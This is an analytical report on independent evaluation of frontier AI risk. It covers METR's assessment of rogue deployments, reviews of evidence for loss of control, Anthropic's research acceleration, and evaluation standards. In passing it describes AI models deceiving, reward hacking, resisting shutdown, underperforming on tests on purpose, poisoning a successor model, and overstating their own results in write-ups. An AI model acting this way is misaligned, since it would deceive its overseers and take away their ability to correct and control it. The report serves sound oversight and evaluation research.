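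| Opportunity | How well safeguards stop hostile customers | What internal agents can access, and who reads their reasoning |

The models' poor choice of strategies is reassuring only about an agent acting alone. A criminal or a spy can choose the strategy himself and use the model for programming, at which it is excellent. This limits reuse of the "means" row, which is the most tempting one to reuse.

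Evaluators running misuse tests may turn off a model's refusals to measure its skill. This changes part of what a study of motive examines, so records of overreach from these tests need careful reading.

### What the design cannot show

METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Companies could leave without any announcement until they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. The option to leave may have influenced METR even if no company used it, since METR knew throughout that a participant could withdraw. METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. In some cases, it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

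Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some supporting details were left out without a note. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments, but the companies had no right to approve the public report. This made it more independent than the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment, which OpenAI could review and approve.

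In a progress report to its supporters, METR calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development to date. It adds that it could state its limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. This is compatible with the admissions about accountability, but only because better access can make METR's own conclusion firmer without giving outsiders any more means of checking it.

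Much of the evidence still came from the companies. METR could run their models itself, but it could not independently establish how a company had trained a model or whether the list of incidents was complete. Other reviews depend on companies even more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

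An assessment of rogue deployments doesn't cover less direct ways of undermining human control. Apollo Research mentions one, a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor. An agent could attempt this during an authorised task, on authorised computers, while its user watched. This wouldn't be a rogue deployment, and the agent would need few of the skills at which METR found the models weak. METR's upper limit therefore doesn't apply to loss of control in general.

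Publishing more would help with some of these problems. *total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just run a months-long assessment of this kind, complains that evaluators have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public. This puts the burden on the evaluators, who have less information than the company and usually less power to insist.

### The wider evidence on loss of control

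*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reached a more guarded verdict than METR's. It reviewed 19 published experimental studies of eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. Three of the researchers independently scored every study on construct validity (whether the test measures the property it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers the whole of that property) and external validity (whether the result holds outside the experiment).

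A study counts as speculative if any of its three scores is "insufficient". Otherwise, if most of its scores are "reasonable", its finding is highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the finding's direction. If most are "proceed with caution", the finding is only weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The judgements on each property follow from the judgements on the studies.

| Property | Judgement | Evidence |
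|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, the broadest base |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two independent studies that agree |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow settings, or both |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies that point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The strongest study is against, two others are for |

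(Goal misgeneralisation means that a model learns a goal that works in training and leads it astray elsewhere.)

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that it exists but has serious limitations. The phrase is not an estimate of probability. No study had high external validity, mostly because researchers worked in artificial settings. METR's "plausibly" is a judgement about what particular agents could do at particular companies, so the two conclusions don't conflict.

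Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that, under the scoring rules, a study that finds dangerous behaviour in a contrived setting can get the same "speculative" label as a study that finds nothing. They also think that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. For those properties, a low grade may reflect the limits of safe testing more than the models themselves. The review can also overstate the danger, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

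A bigger problem is that the studies only cover models up to mid-2025, and their judgement on situational awareness already looks dated beside later evidence that models recognise tests. The findings differ partly because the tests measure different things. The older studies struggled to separate a model's knowledge of itself from text it had memorised, whereas evaluators can see from a model's reasoning and behaviour that it recognises a test.

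METR's incidents avoid the worst of the artificiality because many of them happened during real work, but outsiders can't rerun them. A published experiment on a public model can be rerun but is more artificial, so both sources are useful. The review also notes that autonomous replication and persuasion matter for misuse as well, so the same testing work can serve both threats. The tasks can be shared, but the threshold and the amount of human help would still have to differ.

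### Three questions and three kinds of evidence

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims. Cotra, who helped lead the Frontier Risk Report, thinks that most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra says investigators should first produce far more concrete evidence and publish enough of it for outside scientists to judge for themselves.

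METR has since divided its work into questions of alignment, control and acceleration, which only partly match means, motive and opportunity. Alignment replaces motive and adds the question of what training may have hidden from a company's record of incidents. Control, or whether agents could get away with serious harm, combines means and opportunity. It covers more than rogue deployments, since it would include sabotage by an agent that never leaves its assigned task. Acceleration was part of the background in the Frontier Risk Report and now has its own investigation.

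A single score for all three would be convenient, and there are good reasons not to want one. The first two questions can be combined, at least on paper:

chance of serious harm = chance that agents attempt it × chance that they get away with it

In a hypothetical case, evaluators can only put the chance of an attempt over some period between 0.001% and 1%, because training may have hidden the signs. They have measured control well, and put the chance of getting away with an attempt between 10% and 30%. Multiplying the two gives a range of 0.0001% to 0.3%, a 3,000-fold spread. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from alignment, but this can't be seen from the combined figure. Measuring control more precisely would hardly narrow the range.

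The two parts also call for different responses. A company can improve control within days by restricting what agents can access, but it may have to retrain the model if the problem comes from training. A single change can also improve one measurement and worsen another. For example, training can make visible misbehaviour rarer but the remaining misbehaviour harder to find, so the number of recorded incidents would fall even though the overall situation had become worse.

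Acceleration doesn't belong in the product at all, because it is a rate. Its main bearing on the other two is how long their answers stay good:

useful life of a finding = safety margin ÷ rate of capability growth

A margin equal to six months of progress at the old pace lasts three months if the pace doubles. Measuring the rate of progress also takes different evidence, such as records of how research gets done, and companies guard that evidence closely. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A periodic assessment still needs some estimate of the rate, because without one nobody can say when the next assessment is due.

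## Two readings of AI research acceleration at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR, working partly from the same internal figures, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a capability threshold. Between the two reports, Epoch AI published a test in which leading models did badly at independently inventing a better way to train AI.

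### Ways to measure the speed-up

| Measure | Figure for 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% in September | Whether the code was worth writing, and who decided what to build |
| Share of research and development work that Claude led | 26% in August, under 1% in February | How important the work was, and how much faster it went |
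| Staff's estimates of their own speed-up | About 12-fold in informal reports | Time spent waiting for experiments, and errors of self-assessment |
| Pace of capability improvement | About twice the earlier pace | What caused the change |
| Success at a research problem without human help | Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% of a human method's gain | What people and AI achieve together |

The code figure comes from a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Earlier in the year it was over 80%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. But code is only one input to research. A model may use more lines than a person would for the same job, or write tools that nobody would have bothered to build by hand. The share also has little room left to rise, so it could barely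 increase even if the pace of research doubled again.

Anthropic estimated the 26% itself, using ratings from its own models, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude did this work under human supervision. If a company handed an AI the quarter of its projects that its researchers cared least about, it might finish its main projects no sooner.

Staff surveys are meant to measure speed directly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it.

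The pace of improvement measures results instead of effort. Anthropic tracks it with AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic used the index for Claude Mythos Preview, lists its weaknesses. Few benchmarks are hard enough for the strongest models, and the choice of benchmarks affects the score. The measured pace also reflects the work that went into a model, not what that model will contribute to its successors. If the pace rose steadily over a year to three times its old level, the average for that year would be only twice the old level.

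### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall capabilities. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest rate it had sustained without them over at least three model generations.
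- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

At double the rate, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline rate. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a company at double the rate would make in one. Anthropic stresses that doubling the rate of progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. It clarified the definition in April, after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer.

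This standard is fairly easy to meet, since the doubling only has to be expected and AI's role in it only has to be plausible. That suits a warning threshold, because a company that waited for proof might already have used one model to build the next.

The threshold also covers several threats. When a developer crosses it, the policy recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even state-backed teams could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and models that have acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic recommends these steps for the whole industry and does not commit to following them unilaterally. It plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, and use AI to search those logs for signs of trouble.

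### What Anthropic reported in August

In its August report, Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low". According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident in that estimate than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company saw early signs of acceleration. Anthropic also had a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so looking only at released models would miss some of the progress.

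The private version of the report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

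Anthropic has a reasonable defence. If it believed its central estimate was probably too high, "not yet by a factor of 2" was its honest best guess. But readers could not tell from that wording that the estimate was almost 2, or that the company thought the actual acceleration might have passed 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

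### METR's estimate

METR's assessment ran for eleven weeks, from August to October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

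Those scores implied that capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

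Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), points out that the results for the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, with the rate otherwise staying the same. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so at least they weren't setting out to confirm one.

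When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

A doubling is more striking against this baseline than against an older one. Epoch AI found that progress on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, and nearly all of METR's baseline period comes after that. The 2024 change also suggests that a new approach to training can nearly double the pace even when AI does little of the research, which is a reason for caution about what caused a later doubling.

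### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Most of its remaining reasons are not public, because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying that they could accelerate other developers. According to METR, researchers at both organisations had access to the redacted material but were unsure how to interpret it.

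Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Training compute produces the finished model, while R&D compute runs the experiments that test researchers' ideas. Ruling out the first as a cause doesn't rule out the second. Tadepalli uses a simple model of the relationship:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

In this model, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if R&D compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

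Anthropic could settle part of this dispute by disclosing how much its R&D compute grew. The rest depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added compute only because AI had made its researchers so productive, it would be reasonable to credit AI with the whole gain. But someone deciding whether to regulate R&D compute, which is Tadepalli's interest, has good reason to count compute's contribution separately. Applying Anthropic's threshold may not require settling that question, because 40% could also be a "substantial" part.

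Another disagreement is about how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. In the policy's example, if computing power still grew threefold a year, an 81-fold gain would require algorithms to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3³, that is three times the old pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a similar speed-up of two to three times. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) In Cotra's simple model, labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because researchers use up the easy ideas first, Cotra guesses that the speed-up now needed is about tenfold. Each researcher would then do ten days' work in one day, which is a much bigger advantage than having ten times as many researchers.

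Anthropic had earlier used a very different conversion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, which would be 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Redwood's author thinks about fivefold would be enough, if "productivity" means how fast people work. So a fourfold gain reported in a staff survey could put the company far from its threshold or almost at it, depending on the conversion.

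### Crossing the threshold on expectation

Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its securities filings had to describe its risks. Early in November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra compared METR's report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

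On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed from current models. Anthropic reached the same conclusion as Cotra on different grounds. Its statement leaves open whether the July models had already crossed the threshold, which METR considered plausible.

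METR's numbers show why a company might prefer to rely on expectation. The estimate is 1.9, just under two, with an interval that extends down to 1.5. A company that required 95% confidence in an observed doubling would have to wait for more data, and by then the models might have changed again. The word "expect" lets the company add safeguards without first settling whether the past year's figure was 1.9 or 2.1. It also lets the company avoid saying when the observed pace passed the threshold, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the August report gave enough warning.

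### A test without human researchers

For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent one.

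This is consistent with METR's report that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that the company had not reached the point where a model designs and develops its own successor.

An AI can greatly speed up a team even if it achieves little by itself. Suppose a project takes people ten weeks. They spend two weeks finding a promising idea and judging the results, and eight writing code and running experiments. If AI cuts the eight weeks to two, the project takes four weeks, and the team works 2.5 times as fast. But the same AI may achieve almost nothing by itself if it can't find a promising idea.

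The two studies also covered different models, since Anthropic's staff had internal models that Epoch AI could not test. Epoch AI's result concerns a single training method. A low score on that problem is good evidence that the two models tested could not replace the researchers who solved it, but weak evidence of how much an AI would have sped up those researchers.

### Which disagreements more evidence could settle

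| Question | What the disagreement is about | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "Less than two" or "roughly two" in August? | How to report nearly the same number | Publishing the estimate with its range |
| Is the pace 1.4 or 1.9 times the old one? | Evidence | Outside tests of Anthropic's older models |
| Did AI cause 80% of it, or less than half? | Evidence about R&D compute, and the meaning of "due to AI" | Data on R&D compute, and a stated rule for counting it |
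| Must labour speed up 5-fold or 40-fold to double progress? | The model that connects labour to progress | Tracking both over several model generations |
| Does a 2% score conflict with a twofold speed-up? | Two different quantities, AI alone and people with AI | Naming which one a claim is about |

More access would help most with the second and third rows. It would do nothing for the last, where both numbers can be right.

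### Choosing a measure for a decision

The expected pace of improvement is a good basis for deciding when to add safeguards, because acting a few months early usually does less harm than acting late. It is less useful for choosing which safeguards to add, because a thief who steals Anthropic's best model does not also get its researchers and computers. A state with its own laboratories might gain much of the same speed-up, but a small criminal group would not. An AI agent that escapes and tries to improve itself would also lack a research staff, so a test like Epoch AI's is more relevant to that threat. That test should reassure people only about the models it covered, since newer ones may do better.

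Forecasters need the pace too, preferably including internal models, each dated from when staff could first use it. They may also want the share of work that Claude leads, because it could show a change before the benchmarks do. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the ratings keep the same meaning while the models that produce them change.

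The larger uncertainty is whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It might not compound, because good ideas become harder to find and experiments still need computers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions include METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so forecasters cannot check the conclusion that matters most to them.

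When a figure is used to inform the public, it matters whether outsiders can check it and whether people will repeat it accurately. The share of code is easy to repeat but also easy to mistake for a share of research. METR's estimate is more meaningful, but the Associated Press story opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and mentioned only later that this applied to well-specified tasks. Other researchers can also test the models that Epoch AI used, but many readers will take a score of 2% to mean that AI contributes little to research.

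Anthropic could have given readers a better figure in August without revealing how it trains its models. It later let METR publish an estimate of 1.9 with an interval around it, so such a figure was evidently not too sensitive to share. Readers would have learned much more from "just under two, probably a little high, possibly over" than from "not yet".

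## How evaluation teams set shared standards

Anthropic and METR argued over research acceleration partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how to report an estimate just short of a threshold. Evaluation teams often have a more basic problem, which is that two teams can test the same model carefully and reach opposite verdicts because they made different choices before starting.

Suppose two institutes test whether a model can attack a company's network.

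- Threat model: one institute has a criminal gang in mind, and the other an AI agent already inside the network.
- Test design: one uses short exercises, and the other a full simulated network.
- Elicitation effort: one gives the model two hours and standard tools, while the other spends a month improving its prompts and software.
- Threshold: one would raise the alarm at a 10% success rate, and the other at 50%.
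- Reporting: one publishes every run, and the other only an average, so outsiders can't tell which of the earlier choices caused the disagreement.

Stating an evaluation's purpose narrows these choices but doesn't settle them all. If both institutes know that the result will be used to decide how much access to give an agent, neither would choose the criminal gang as its threat model or a test in which a human expert supplies the missing steps. Existing standards cover reporting most thoroughly and thresholds least.

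### Three types of capability assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the forum's members, which are leading AI companies, test for dangerous capabilities. It sorts their methods into three types.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the company infers that it adds no risk. If the two score about the same, the company can rely on the safeguards that made the older model acceptable, as long as it applies them in a similar way. The method takes little work, but the benchmarks must track the relevant danger and still separate strong models from each other, and the company must test both models in the same way. Evaluators must also check that a low score reflects inability rather than refusal or deliberate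 underperformance. The comparison can miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer.

The comparison also depends on what use the company judged the older model safe for. If that was release as a public chatbot, a lower score for its successor is little help in deciding whether to give the successor an engineer's credentials.

A bottleneck assessment tests a model for a skill that, according to experts, an attacker can't succeed without. If experts think novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill, evaluators test whether the model can guide novices through laboratory work. The experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, or the evaluators may set the task at the wrong difficulty. In the laboratory trial of novices, many participants failed to choose the right pieces of DNA, a step that requires no manual skill. Bottlenecks also depend on the actor. *Declare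 and Justify* gives a reason to doubt that an AI acting alone would need the same skills as a person.

In a threat simulation assessment, evaluators act out a large part of the scenario, for example by having novices attempt a safe version of the work with and without the model. They then don't have to guess what the bottleneck is. But they must balance realism against safety, and may need more participants to detect an effect than the laboratory trial had.

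The forum presents the types of assessment roughly as a sequence. A relative assessment is usually enough for weaker models, a bottleneck assessment comes next, and a simulation follows if no bottleneck remains. Companies may also run them in parallel.

The stated purpose of all three types is to find out whether a model has the capabilities that a company's safety framework specified in advance. But the forum is describing practice, so it does not require anyone to state a purpose. It mainly covers weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. It treats loss of control only as a matter of ability, mentioning that some developers use similar methods to test whether models can deceive people and undermine control. It leaves to other work the question of whether a model is aligned.

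### STREAM and the reporting of biology tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how AI companies report chemical and biological benchmark tests. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies when drafting it.

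STREAM comes close to requiring reports to state the purpose of each test. For each one, a report must identify the type of attacker, the means of attack and the AI capability of concern. For full credit, it must also give the scores that would indicate that the capability is present or absent, and state whether the company chose those scores before running the test. In one of the standard's model answers, a score below 60%, the level of an undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, while a score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has it, and further testing is needed.

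The first version does not cover loss of control, uplift trials or red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. Extending it to loss of control would probably take more work, because questions about what the agent can access and who is monitoring it would have to replace "type of attacker" and "means of attack".

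The standard also grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the company describes it completely. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Companies may withhold hazardous details if an independent body sees those details and vouches for them.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what evidence would overturn the company's conclusion.

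One of their examples shows how much a small choice of format can matter. OpenAI ran a version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A company using the first version for a relative capability assessment would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

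Even with a detailed rubric, grading the reports took judgement. Two analysts independently graded most of the evaluations, and all three authors then discussed the disagreements. They settled a few by majority vote and invited the companies to object before finalising the grades. All three had helped write STREAM, so evaluators new to it would probably agree less often.

### Rules about the evaluators

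AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators' independence, access and openness about their work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the forum.

AEF-1 can apply as easily to work on loss of control as to work on misuse, because it concerns working conditions rather than the content of tests. It doesn't prescribe a purpose or a threat model, so two teams could both comply with it and still be answering different questions.

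Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard doesn't secure independence either. The check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but the rules do not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access, which gives them a reason to go easy on a company. The forum could close the gaps about jobs and ownership by adding questions to its form, but this last problem is harder to fix that way, because an evaluator who depends on a company's permission will still want to be invited back.

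The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter, which had over 100 signatories when it appeared in September, says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. The letter also calls on companies to take in several evaluation organisations and encourage them to publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff. Publishing these differences is useful because a disagreement between two competent teams is often the first sign that they made different assumptions.

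### Guidance from governments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written guidance on misuse, AI 800-1. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced a second draft in January 2025 and described its practices as voluntary, so the guidance can't require anyone to state a purpose. Because it addresses misuse, it also doesn't cover an AI acting on its own. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an advocacy group, welcomed that the new draft was more explicit about its limited scope.

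NIST is also helping to develop a general standard for testing AI. Its outline treats a test's purpose as one of the factors that should shape its design. But NIST does not plan to recommend specific methods, because the field is changing too quickly.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force, since companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. Signatories must show that their evaluations are reproducible and have internal and external validity. External validity depends on which real conditions matter, so a test might have it for a criminal using a chatbot but not for an AI agent inside a company. The code links evaluations to broad categories of risk, which helps, but evaluators need a narrower purpose to judge external validity.

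The EU is also working out who may evaluate models and what they may see. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety organisation, draft EU rules would let the Commission's evaluations cover a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company's own employees have. This could matter more for evaluating loss of control than misuse, because an agent might abuse internal permissions that customers don't see.

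The clearest rule about purpose is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that test AI. The network's members include the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU. The paper tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and to state this in their report. They should then define exactly what they want to measure and check that the test measures it.

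The guidance also helps with elicitation, where "treating models the same" can mean using the same scoring rules or the same prompts. Evaluators should always use the same scoring rules. Two teams should also hold prompts constant if they are comparing models under fixed conditions. But if they want to know the most each model can do, giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability.

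The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mainly tests of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, propensity tests, uplift studies and attempts to break safeguards, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. This excludes most of the evidence about loss of control and much of the evidence about misuse. The network considers the omitted areas important and may address them later.

Institutes that test models jointly face these questions in practice, because each must know what the others did to tell whether a different result comes from the model or the method. In its report on the network's discussions, UK AISI lists several open questions, including how flexible a shared report template should be. Attendees also observed that evaluations do not always measure risk. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a result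 would inform. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes maximum transparency as the default, so that others can judge an evaluation's limits and repeat it where possible.

Together, these instruments settle less than their number suggests.

| Choice | What current instruments do | What teams still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | STREAM requires one for chemical and biological tests, and the EU code lists broad risks | Which actor and route to test for, especially in loss of control |
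| Test design | The Frontier Model Forum describes three types, and the EU code requires validity | Which safe tasks can represent the harm |
| Elicitation effort | STREAM requires a description, and the institutes' network gives practical advice | How much effort is enough |
| Threshold | STREAM asks for the scores that would count as strong evidence | Where to set them |
| Reporting | STREAM covers one field in detail, and the network wants the purpose stated | How to report tests of agents and their tendencies |

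### Measuring agreement between two teams

A threshold is of limited use as a shared standard if competent teams can't agree whether a model has crossed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that thresholds be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. Equal resources matter because a team with ten times the computing budget might bring out an ability the other team never saw. The recommendations, from the University of California, Berkeley, cover deception and the loss of human oversight as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

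Agreement is something teams can measure. In an invented example, two teams each judge whether 20 existing evaluations are adequate.

| | Team B: adequate | Team B: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: adequate | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Team A: inadequate | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. That sounds respectable, but they would often agree even if each team handed out its verdicts at random. Team A calls 65% of the evaluations adequate and Team B calls 55% adequate, so the agreement expected by chance is

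0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.45 = 51.5%

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete:

κ = (0.70 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.38

So the teams have covered only 38% of the distance between chance and full agreement.

Suppose their instructions asked only whether each evaluation was "adequate". Team A assumed the purpose was to judge the risk from criminals, while Team B assumed it was to judge the risk from an agent acting alone. The four evaluations that only Team A accepted are hacking tests in which a person gives the model hints. They are reasonable tests of what a criminal could do with the model's help, but poor tests of what the model could do alone. The teams disagree on the remaining two because they judge the quality of the tasks differently, not because they assumed different purposes.

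If someone tells both teams that the purpose is to judge misuse, Team B accepts the four hacking tests, the teams agree on 18 of 20 evaluations, and kappa rises to 0.76. If the stated purpose is to judge an agent acting alone, Team A rejects the four instead, and kappa is 0.80. Either way, most of the disagreement disappears without anyone learning anything new about the tests. More training in how to apply the rubric would not have helped, because both teams were right about those four evaluations for the purpose each had in mind.

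A real study would need more than 20 evaluations, because with only 20 an approximate 95% confidence interval for the original kappa runs from about 0 to 0.8. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If both teams had called the same 14 evaluations adequate and disagreed on the other six, split 4 to 2 as before, raw agreement would still be 70% but kappa would be −0.15. Publishing the whole table is therefore safer than publishing kappa alone.

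High agreement doesn't show that the teams are right, either. Two teams that trusted the easier version of the virology test would have agreed that o3 was no improvement on o1.

### Outside validation of risk models

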